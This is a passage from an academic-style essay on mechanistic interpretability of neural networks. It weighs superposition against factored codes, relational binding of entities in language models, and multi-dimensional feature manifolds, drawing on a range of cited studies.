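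Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use similar standards to defend features as counterparts of human concepts. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose strongest activations occurred only for the bridge and which changed the model's output when steered. They also argue that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions. If a state's function is to represent the bridge, its activation for something else is an error, much like a person misapplying a concept.

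Steering at extreme values is weaker evidence here than they suggest, because Yetman's conditions concern information the system actually uses in its behaviour. A better test is to suppress a latent that has activated normally, as Anthropic did with its "green" latents.

Even a causal test may leave it unclear what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. The state could represent dogs, with the horse case being an error, or it could correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light". Correlation is not enough to settle which, because the state correlates with both. The paper also cites a proof that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between activations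 and the properties researchers look for.

This puzzle matters for superposition because interference is supposed to be an error. The Arabic latent in the one-layer model also responded, mostly weakly, to some tokens that were not in Arabic script. These weak activations could be interference, mistakes by the SAE's encoder, or part of what the latent represents. Calling them interference assumes that we already know what the feature is.

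Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. This suggests testing whether later layers use the weak activations. If they don't, that is a reason to call the activations noise. If they use them to predict text, "Arabic script" is too narrow a description.

### Working without a definition

Defenders can reply that scientists often use a term productively before they can define it. Elhage and colleagues warn against settling on a definition too early and cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which mathematicians keep revising their definition of a polyhedron as counterexamples to a theorem appear. Landau and Keren likewise consider the loose engineering sense of "representation" useful. Researchers did not need an exact definition of "feature" to find the Golden Gate Bridge latent or steer a model with it.

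This is a good defence of the research, but a looser definition can also protect a hypothesis from counterexamples, as Smith has complained. The defence is also weaker for a claim about how many features there are than for a claim that some interpretable direction exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, points out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

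Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without insisting that only one of these levels is real, and the best level depends on what they want to explain. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who expects a unique list of features. The lack of such a list should not trouble researchers who use SAEs to investigate particular behaviours, but it is more of a problem for the superposition hypothesis, because there may then be no single number of features to compare with the number of dimensions.

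The hypothesis could still be true if every reasonable way of counting gave more features than dimensions. If later layers made separate use of a million directions in a 5,000-dimensional layer during ordinary operation, disagreements about how to count dogs and greyhounds would hardly matter. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet do not establish anything like this, because Templeton and colleagues tested the effects of only a small fraction of the millions of latents they found.

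## The case for factored codes

The packing argument is somewhat weaker if networks use factored codes, which give each independent part of the world, such as colour or shape, its own subspace. Ten colours and ten shapes make a hundred coloured shapes, but twenty directions can describe them all. The features might then be few enough to fit without overlap.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, used a neuroscience example from Thorpe (1989) to explain how factoring differs from superposition. A group of neurons, each either on or off, has to represent an object's colour and shape. Thorpe described four codes for this, which neuroscientists might place on a scale from "local" to "distributed". The comparison below uses six colours and six shapes, which give 36 possible objects. In it, a linear readout is a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of these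 neurons' outputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold.

| Code | Neurons | What turns on for a red square | What a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 36 | One neuron for "red square" | Any set of objects |
| Semi-local | 12 | One neuron for "red" and one for "square" | Any set of colours or of shapes, but only some sets of objects |
| Semi-distributed | 8 | Two of four colour neurons and two of four shape neurons | Any one colour or shape, but only some sets of them |
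| Highly distributed | 6 | An arbitrary pattern across all six | Any one object, but few colours or shapes |

The local code is wasteful but very flexible. A later neuron can fire for red circles and blue squares but not for red squares or blue circles. No linear readout of the semi-local code can do this. A red circle and a blue square together use the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a red square and a blue circle. The readout's values for the two objects therefore add up to the same total in each pair, so if both objects in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too. Because the two pairs use the same neurons, the semi-local code also cannot record which colour belongs to which shape when two objects are present, a problem that relational accounts address.

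In return, the semi-local code generalises. A later neuron that responds to "red" works for every red shape, including shapes that were never red in training. The highly distributed code can represent 36 objects with six neurons because six neurons have 64 on/off patterns. But it does not generalise in the same way, since the patterns for the six red objects need not have anything in common. It also cannot represent something in between, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners.

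The semi-distributed code mixes the two approaches. Four neurons form six possible pairs, so each of the six colours can turn on its own pair. Every colour neuron responds to three colours, which makes it polysemantic, but each colour still has its own direction. The six colour directions share four dimensions, which is superposition, and colours still combine freely with shapes. However, the code can be ambiguous when two colours are present. If all four colour neurons are on, any of three different pairs of colours could be responsible.

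Olah concluded that Thorpe's codes vary in how much they use superposition and, separately, in how much they use composition, which means describing an object by several independent features. Spratling (2005) had already complained in *Local versus distributed* that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly.

A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code by adding up the activations of the six neurons for red objects, although the code has no feature for red. A successful probe therefore does not show that a network represents colour as a separate factor.

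### How composition and superposition compete

Olah uses a counting argument to explain why the two strategies compete. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each feature needs just one pattern, and the layer can represent about 2ᵐ features. A network can use its patterns to represent combinations or additional features, but it cannot maximize both.

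Sparsity allows a compromise. For 100 features, the smallest possible number of neurons depends on how many can be active together:

| Features active at once | Patterns needed | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 101 | 7 |
| At most 2 | 5,051 | 13 |
| At most 5 | about 79 million | 27 |
| Any number | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

These are minimums, and a network would need a nonlinear step to read such tightly packed codes. But they show that a layer can allow some composition and still hold many more features than it has neurons. Olah calls the combinations that never occur "holes", where the network can store other features.

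Factored codes and superposition are therefore compatible. A layer of 5,000 dimensions could represent 50,000 reusable factors in superposition. The two views differ on how many factors there are and how often they are active. The packing argument assumes that features are usually absent. This is true of "red" but not of colour as a whole, since every visible object has some colour. If a network's factors are always active, as colour is, the layer has to represent all of them all the time, and superposition is much less useful.

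### Six factors or nine conjunctions

Suppose a layer has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for a red square is the sum of the "red" and "square" directions. These six directions describe all nine coloured shapes. An SAE with enough latents could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue circle". These latents represent conjunction features.

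The usual sparsity penalty favours conjunctions. To describe a red square by its factors, the SAE uses two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent for "red square" points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the conjunction's penalty is 29% lower. An SAE with only six latents can't give each of the nine conjunctions its own latent, but a wider one can, so widening the dictionary can replace factors with conjunctions.

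A researcher who treated those nine latents as the network's features would find nine directions spanning only five dimensions, and would report superposition even though the layer's actual features do not overlap. As attributes are added, the number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of factors. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 factors but have 100,000 combinations. A dictionary with millions of latents has room for many of these combinations, which may be one cause of feature splitting.

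Defenders can reply that some conjunction features are real. For example, a red octagon is a stop sign, and once a neuron has detected the combination and added a "stop sign" direction to the residual stream, later layers can use that direction as a new feature. A latent's label cannot show whether this has happened, but one useful test is whether the activation for the combination equals the sum of the activations for its parts or contains something extra.

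### A toy experiment with composed features

In 2024, Evan Anders and three colleagues looked for this effect in a toy model, in an experiment that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) later cited. Every input had one of two x features and one of two y features, like a colour and a shape, and each feature had a strength between 0 and 1. A network with two hidden dimensions learned to compress and rebuild the inputs. It stored the two x features as opposite directions on one axis and the two y features the same way on the other.

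They then trained SAEs on the hidden activations. When the two features on an input always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found even a single original feature. Most latents pointed off the axes, towards combinations of an x and a y feature. When the two strengths were independent, the SAEs found these combinations even more cleanly. Penalizing latents that pointed in similar directions did not help.

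Readers objected that the SAEs had no way to determine which features the experimenters intended, because a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. This is a good objection to the version with equal strengths, where every activation lies on a diagonal, so the combinations are the better description. The experimenters accepted the point.

The objection is weaker when the strengths are independent, because the activations then roughly fill a square whose sides run parallel to the original axes, so the data contain some information about those axes. The sparsity penalty does not use this information. Averaged over such a square, the penalty is lower for latents on the diagonals (0.94) than for latents on the original axes (1.00).

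In a third version, three quarters of the inputs had only one feature, which put most activations on the original axes. More SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. By the same arithmetic, the original features have a lower penalty here than the combinations, 0.63 against 0.77. The SAEs that missed them therefore probably did so more because SAEs are hard to train in so few dimensions than because they favor combinations. A reader pointed to an earlier toy experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which the planted features were recovered perfectly under some settings. The later experiment shows that a dictionary can list combinations where a network has factors, but not how often this happens in large models.

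### Transformers trained on a world with parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested for factored representations without using dictionaries in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated artificial data from known parts, worked out what a factored representation of that data should look like, and checked whether the representations in trained networks matched it.

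Their simplest kind of part moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can keep a running estimate of how likely each state is. Two numbers are enough to record it, since the three probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose N such processes run side by side. A network that tracks them jointly needs a probability for every combination of hidden states, while a network that tracks them separately needs two numbers for each process:

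joint: 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions

factored: 2N dimensions

A joint code needs 8 dimensions for two processes and 242 for five, while a factored code needs only 4 and 10. If the processes are independent, the factored code loses no information, because the joint probabilities are the products of the separate ones. This also holds when the processes influence one another, as long as the beliefs about them remain independent after the tokens are observed.

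The main experiment used five processes, three of them of the kind just described. The other two had no finite set of hidden states, but two numbers were also enough to track each of them. Each combination of the five symbols became one of 432 tokens, and nothing in a token showed that it had parts. Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with four layers and a width of 120, to predict the next token.

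At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the end, 11 did. The theory predicts 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one, which has 242 dimensions in full. On its own, this result would be weaker evidence for factoring, because the layer had a width of 120 and could not have reached 135. But models four times as wide, with room for all 242 dimensions, also learned factored representations.

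The researchers next varied one process's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions the activations moved in. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, while all five together took up 12; the two numbers would match if the subspaces shared no dimensions. A direct measure of overlap also fell during training, though only for the two main directions of each process, the two that the theory predicts. When each process depended on those before it in a chain, the network still needed only 10 dimensions.

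A further experiment tested a case in which factoring loses information. With some probability, a random token replaced the real one. The network can't distinguish random tokens from real ones, and a token that misleads about one process probably misleads about all five. The uncertainties about the processes are therefore linked, and a factored representation discards the links. Even when half the tokens were random, the networks' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At the higher noise levels, the representations later expanded and the predictions improved. Shai and colleagues see the early shrinkage as a built-in preference for factoring. A less ambitious explanation is that a network tends to learn first whatever improves prediction most, and that separate estimates of the processes provide most of the improvement.

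### What the factored account predicts

This theory predicts how many subspaces a network will use, how many dimensions each will have and where the activation for a given text should lie, all before anyone examines the network. A list of sparse directions offers no such predictions, because it can only be compiled by examining the network.

The two accounts also differ on sparsity and overlap. A network always has some estimate of each process's state, so every subspace is in use on every token. Within a subspace, contexts that lead to similar predictions have similar vectors. This similarity carries information, whereas the overlap between features in superposition causes interference.

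Shai and colleagues say this result "invalidates" the assumption behind SAEs that concepts would all be perpendicular if the network had enough dimensions. The result is evidence against SAEs that look for sparse, one-dimensional features, but it is weaker evidence against superposition. Under Olah's revised definition, each of the five subspaces could be one multi-dimensional feature. The network also had 120 dimensions for a ten-dimensional problem, so it did not need superposition. The experiment doesn't show whether the subspaces would overlap if there were thousands of processes.

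A follow-up paper, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), extended the theory to agents that respond to one another. In one experiment, two to five simulated agents passed messages around a circle, as in the game of telephone. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions the transformer used was within one of the factored prediction. With five agents, a joint representation would have needed 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, 11 times as many.

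Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the model used these subspaces. In a system of two agents, they replaced the model's estimate of one agent's state with the estimate it would have formed after a different sequence. The model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new estimate. The method did not work for every process they tried. This is better causal evidence than steering at extreme values, because the inserted estimate is one the model could have reached on its own.

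Hiding some of the agents' actions raised the representation's average number of dimensions from 16 to 27, because the model's uncertainties about the agents became linked. This matters for language models because text leaves out most of what produced it, so natural data may contain many independent parts that do not look independent from the text alone. Ehrlich and colleagues note that the same data can often be factored in several ways, and that nobody knows which one a transformer tends to learn. They also caution that counting dimensions by variance cannot show how many features share those dimensions in superposition.

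### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view of ordinary training. They hypothesise that it tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

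Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. One of these networks drew a skull. The researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, and the resulting image looked identical to the original.

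Because the only inputs were pixel positions, the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry did not appear until the output layer. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorted the image. These differences remained when the researchers tried other axes and changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might have looked disordered only because its meaningful directions did not line up with individual neurons.

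The comparison is striking but narrow. Picbreeder's users favored regular pictures, and its networks grew from simple to complex over many generations. The trained network was trained to match only one image, so representing symmetry would have helped it little. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many related images might produce a more unified representation.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, in all three trials of each. They infer that it used different procedures for the two. But a model with a single procedure for adding could also fail in this way if some inputs disrupted that procedure. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake.

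Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Elhage and colleagues' toy networks developed superposition when they had more features to represent than dimensions. Those features were independent, so there was no shared concept to fracture.

The fractured hypothesis is about how a network computes, whereas Shai and colleagues measured how its activations are arranged. A network can have an orderly representation but compute it in a disorderly way. In Kumar and colleagues' own example, a transformer trained on the board game Othello kept track of the state of the board but updated it with a large collection of narrow local rules.

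*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with Kumar's, tests a method intended to make gradient descent produce more regular representations. The method trains a second network to compress the first network's activations or attention patterns into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and penalises the first network for the reconstruction error. With the best version of the method, a transformer learning division modulo 97 generalised to unseen problems after a median of 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without it. In some settings, even a second network with fixed random weights made learning two to three times faster, so part of the benefit may come from forcing activations into few dimensions. The results show that ordinary training does not always find the most useful representation quickly, but they do not show that the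 improved representation was factored.

### Tests on language models

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for factoring in ten models trained by others, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They used documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They studied how the models represented two timers, the number of sentences since the last change of language and the number since the last change of topic. Each timer had three values, which again gives six factors or nine conjunctions.

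Six contributions, three for each timer, explained most of the differences among the nine combinations. The researchers averaged the activations for each combination and tried to explain the differences by adding one contribution from each timer. On average, this left 10% of the variance unexplained. Noise alone would have left about 5% unexplained in a perfectly additive code, and shuffling the labels left about 50%. On new documents, the additive model predicted the averages slightly better than nine separately measured averages did (81% of the variance against 78%).

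The timers were also largely separable. Removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84% of the ability to decode the language timer, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated only 1.6%. But the planes were not perpendicular. The smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other timer. The code was factored but overlapping, closer to Thorpe's semi-distributed code than to the clean subspaces of the synthetic experiments.

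It is less clear that the models use these planes. Their predictions depended on the position in the schedule, but when Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted an activation from one value of the language timer to the next, the shift had no consistent effect on the predicted text beyond that of an equally large shift for the topic timer. Some philosophers propose functional standards for representation, under which a decodable plane with no demonstrated effect is not yet a feature.

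Factual recall appears to be less neatly factored. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a model's log-probability for a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and another for the task in which the question arises. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this additive account failed at every stage of training, and by the end the interaction between fact and task explained 23% of the variance. Log-probabilities are the output of a long nonlinear computation, so the activations might still represent fact and task separately. But the result counts against the simplest version of the factored account, in which a model stores each fact once and retrieves it the same way for every task.

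## The case that representations are relational

Factored codes reduce the number of features a network needs, but they still describe an input as a collection of features. Some inputs differ only in how their parts are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, gives the example of adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector to represent a scene with both animals. The sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Adding a third vector for "one animal is on top of another" would not distinguish these scenes, since it would be present in both.

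Recording which role or property belongs to which object is called binding. A network could avoid binding by using a separate conjunction feature for each ordered pair of animals, such as "duck on capybara". But for 1,000 animals, it would need 999,000 directions for this one relation, and it would have to learn each of them separately.

### An argument from 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks could not explain a basic fact about thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that the duck is on the capybara can also think that the capybara is on the duck. This is easy to explain if thoughts are structured like sentences, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in a different arrangement. In the networks of the time, nodes had the meanings, and the only basic relation between nodes was that one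 could excite or inhibit another.

They illustrate the difference with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A symbolic machine can make it by copying part of the expression, while a network can make it with a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The label "A and B" has parts but the node does not, and the network would behave the same way under any other labels. Spreading the node over many neurons does not solve the problem, because those neurons do not individually stand for A or B.

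The same point applies to any account that explains a network by listing its features. A latent labelled "duck on capybara" has a label with parts, but this does not show that its direction has corresponding parts. The list also would not explain why a network with this latent can handle a scene with a capybara on a duck.

A network could meet the challenge by implementing a symbolic system. *Systematicity redux* presents a dilemma in which networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a language of thought, in which case they are not an alternative to one. The second option would defeat an attempt to replace symbols with networks, but it is compatible with the superposition hypothesis, which is about how a layer stores variables and does not rule out that they can form larger structures.

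### Binding with matrices

Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways to store such structures in vectors. The simplest is to multiply each part by a matrix that marks its role before adding the parts together:

r = Ax + By

Let x be the upper animal and y the lower one. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0), A leaves a vector unchanged, and B moves a vector's first two numbers to the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

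To find out how strongly feature i is present in the upper animal, the network takes the dot product of r with Avᵢ, where vᵢ is the feature's direction:

Avᵢ · r = (Avᵢ · Ax) + (Avᵢ · By)

If A is a rotation, it preserves dot products, so the first term equals vᵢ · x, the ordinary reading of the feature. The second term is interference from the lower animal. Using Bvᵢ instead reads the feature for the lower animal.

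In the small example, the two roles use separate coordinates, so they do not interfere. If A and B are random rotations of a large space, both roles use all the coordinates, but the network can still read them separately because the rotated directions are nearly perpendicular. The overlap increases interference, and by the earlier estimate for random directions, filling two roles instead of one raises the typical error by about 40%.

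The method extends to longer lists. In r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + …, each matrix defines a slot where the network can store a vector and later retrieve it. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, works somewhat like this. Each attention head takes vectors from other tokens, multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the slots could themselves be in superposition, with no clear boundaries between them. They also caution that the resemblance is inexact, because a single head's matrix has low rank and so discards part of what it copies, and different heads' matrices may not keep their outputs apart.

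Applying the formula repeatedly produces trees. If every parent is M₁ × (left child) + M₂ × (right child), the left child of a right child is multiplied by M₂M₁, and the right child of a left child by M₁M₂. These products usually differ, so each place in the tree has its own set of directions.

An older approach, tensor binding, stores the product of every number in x with every number in y, as the matrix r = xyᵀ. Multiplying r by y gives back x, though possibly with a different length. The drawback is that two vectors of 5,000 numbers produce a matrix of 25 million, which the network would have to compress. Evidence that trained networks do this is mixed. According to the survey, a study of the image and text model CLIP was largely negative, while a study of recurrent networks found some signs of it.

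### One concept, several directions

Matrix binding would affect what an SAE finds. Suppose there are m concepts (m counts concepts here, not dimensions), each with a random direction vᵢ. The vectors x and y are independent sparse sums of these directions, in which each concept is present with probability 1/m. The network stores the pair as

z = x + Ay = (a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ) + (b₁Av₁ + … + bₘAvₘ)

where each a and b is 1 or 0. If A is random, the directions Avᵢ are nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The activations then look exactly like sparse sums of 2m unrelated features, and a good dictionary will contain 2m latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and a tree could produce many more.

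For example, 3,000 concepts would fit into a layer of 5,000 dimensions without overlap, but two copies of each, such as "duck above" and "duck below", would not. A researcher who found 6,000 latents would be right that the layer was in superposition, because the two copies can occur independently and their directions share dimensions. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network had 6,000 concepts. Relational structure may therefore be one reason networks need superposition.

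This derivation describes an ideal case, and Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks behave like it. They propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up a large number of seemingly redundant latents. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes and would also make a dictionary much easier to organise.

Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour sometimes differs from the best direction for steering it. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

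new tᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v be the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, a toxic current word contributes v and a toxic previous word contributes Av. A probe trained on many tokens might learn v + Av, while one trained only on the last word of each prompt, usually a harmless word like "the", might learn Av alone. Both could predict toxic output well, but subtracting Av would remove only the previous word's contribution, and the current word might matter more for what comes next. The best intervention would probably subtract c₁v + c₂Av, with different weights c₁ and c₂.

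This example is hypothetical, and Wattenberg and Viégas call their analysis speculative. Several studies have found that predicting and steering need different vectors, but this mismatch is only weak evidence of echoes. It could have a simpler explanation, because a probe can use correlations that play no part in producing the output.

### Relations that a dictionary could miss

Wattenberg and Viégas also worry about the opposite problem, which is that the usual methods would systematically miss some information, which they call "dark matter". An SAE normally processes one token's activation at a time, but some relations may be visible only when tokens are compared. In the language model BERT, for instance, researchers found a fixed linear map after which the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. An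 SAE could reconstruct both vectors perfectly and still not reveal this relation. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens instead.

Identifiers are a harder case because their values have no meaning of their own. A database can link a customer to an order by giving both records the same number. A network would be binding by reference in the same way if it marked "Bob" and "Thailand" with the same arbitrary vector. The vector's value would matter only because it matched another, so the network could use a different vector in the next text, and an SAE might then find no recurring direction to learn.

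### How language models bind facts

The idea of identifiers comes from an experiment. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the activation for each name or country is a sum of two vectors, one for its content and one for a binding ID:

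activation for "Thailand" = content of "Thailand" + ID of the second pair

They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then swapped the two countries' IDs inside LLaMA-30B and left the content unchanged. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now assigned Thailand to Alice and France to Bob. When they swapped the names' IDs as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

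The IDs were less arbitrary than the database comparison suggests. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. The model answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 88% using IDs from the original task and 33% by guessing. Mixtures of IDs also worked, as long as they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. However, the model used a different kind of binding for one question format.

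Later work connected the IDs to the order in which entities are introduced. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that moving an entity's activation along a single axis, which tracks this order, changed which attribute the model assigned to it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended this to longer texts in which each entity has several attributes, such as where a table was manufactured and where it was designed. They used linear regression to predict, from each attribute's activation, its entity's position in the order of introduction and its relation's position. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, two to five dimensions were enough, and across 13 patterns of text the regression explained about 95% of the variation.

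The attributes formed a grid, with one cell for each entity-relation pair. When Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across this grid, the model favoured that attribute most when the activation was in its original cell. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The grid's position varied with subject matter, but adding a fixed vector for each cell largely realigned it. These experiments all used synthetic text, so it is uncertain how well the grid describes ordinary prose.

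The activation at the end of a question also seems to refer to facts by order. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear" and measured how the final token's activation changed when the question moved from the first fact to the second. The proposed formula is again a sum:

activation = an offset for the text + the address of the fact

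Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random directions succeeded in at most 0.01%. Zhou describes the address as "a place in the context, not a meaning". When one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple", the address depended on the number of facts, not the number of names.

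The additive formula holds only partly. The addresses explained 66% of the variance that depended on the question in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma. In some later layers of Llama, copying a whole activation from another text still selected the right fact in 30–36% of cases, while adding the average vector did so in less than 1%. The information was still present in those layers, but no longer as a vector that could be added in any text.

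Models also don't rely on order alone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They replaced the final token's activation with one from a second prompt, designed so that each way of retrieving the answer would produce a different word. Position worked well at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it determined only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. The models also retrieved answers by the word in the question and by a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three predicted Gemma's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the answers as equally likely.

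The pointer was a clear case of binding by reference. When it pointed to "cod" in the second prompt, the model did not answer "cod" if the first prompt did not mention cod. The same replacement one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so by then the activation contained the answer itself. Because Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced whole activations, their results do not show whether the three signals combine linearly within an activation.

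These experiments make "dark matter" less worrying in one respect, because many identifiers follow a regular order that simple linear methods can recover. But the researchers found these identifiers by comparing texts that differed in known ways, not by training a dictionary and reading its labels.

### Whether attention completes the account

Defenders of superposition can accept all this and still argue that binding needs only feature directions and attention. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the output of an attention head as one or more bound pairs, and the residual stream as a superposition of many such pairs. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain heads compare IDs.

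Attention is well suited to this. An attention head scores an earlier token by computing q · Wk, where q is the current token's activation, k is the earlier token's activation and W is a learned matrix. If q contains the second entity's ID and W matches it with the second attribute's ID, that attribute receives the highest score and the head copies its content. Both the IDs and the content can be ordinary directions. *Attention as Binding* concedes that real models only approximate this scheme, because their vectors overlap and one head often has several functions.

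Binding may not require attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network could not succeed by memorising who was tall. Swapping the binding IDs changed the answer to the other attribute 100% of the time, both in a transformer and in a plain network without attention. The rate fell to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture, though they do not know how the plain network carries out the binding.

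The reply defends the weak linear representation hypothesis well, since in most of these experiments researchers could rebind facts by adding a vector. But it does not defend the claim that a long enough list of features describes a model completely. The lists for "Bob" and "Thailand" might both include "second", but neither list contains the fact that Bob lives in Thailand. That fact depends on how the network compares the two tokens, so a complete description would have to include the comparison too.

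The experiments also provide little direct support for superposition itself. None of them compared the number of features in a layer with its number of dimensions, and the binding information occupied only a few dimensions out of thousands. The IDs also don't look like the rare features of the packing argument, because every entity in these texts needs one. The later layers of Llama are harder to reconcile with the reply, because the address survived there in the whole activation but not in any vector shared across texts. The address might still be linear within each text, as with the shifting grids of Dai and colleagues, but a dictionary with one fixed direction per feature would not capture it.

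## The case for manifolds as the unit of representation

Binding IDs in language models are ordered, and a vector partway between two of them can still work as an ID. Many ordinary variables are ordered too. Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and orange lies between red and yellow. A list of feature directions does not record which values are neighbours. On the manifold view, a model represents such a variable as a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, and each point on it stands for one value. For weekdays, the feature is the whole loop, and the direction for "Tuesday" is one point on it.

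### When several dimensions make one feature

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude planes that merely contain two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they divide into two parts, a and b, and either of these conditions holds:

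1. The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b).
2. The data fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero.

Latitude and longitude roughly meet the first condition, so they count as two features. A code with a separate axis for each dog breed meets the second, because only one axis is in use at a time. A circle meets neither condition, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, however the axes are rotated, and no straight line passes through more than two points of the circle.

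Real activations meet these conditions only to a degree. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how much information a and b share at the rotation where they share least, and what fraction of the points fits in a thin straight band. For the days of the week, a and b shared 0.95 bits, and a thin band could hold 48% of the points. Typical candidates did worse on both measures, with less shared information and more points in the band.

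A single SAE latent cannot represent a circle, so an SAE that reconstructs one will probably use several latents with similar directions. To find candidates, they therefore grouped latents by direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two measures combined.

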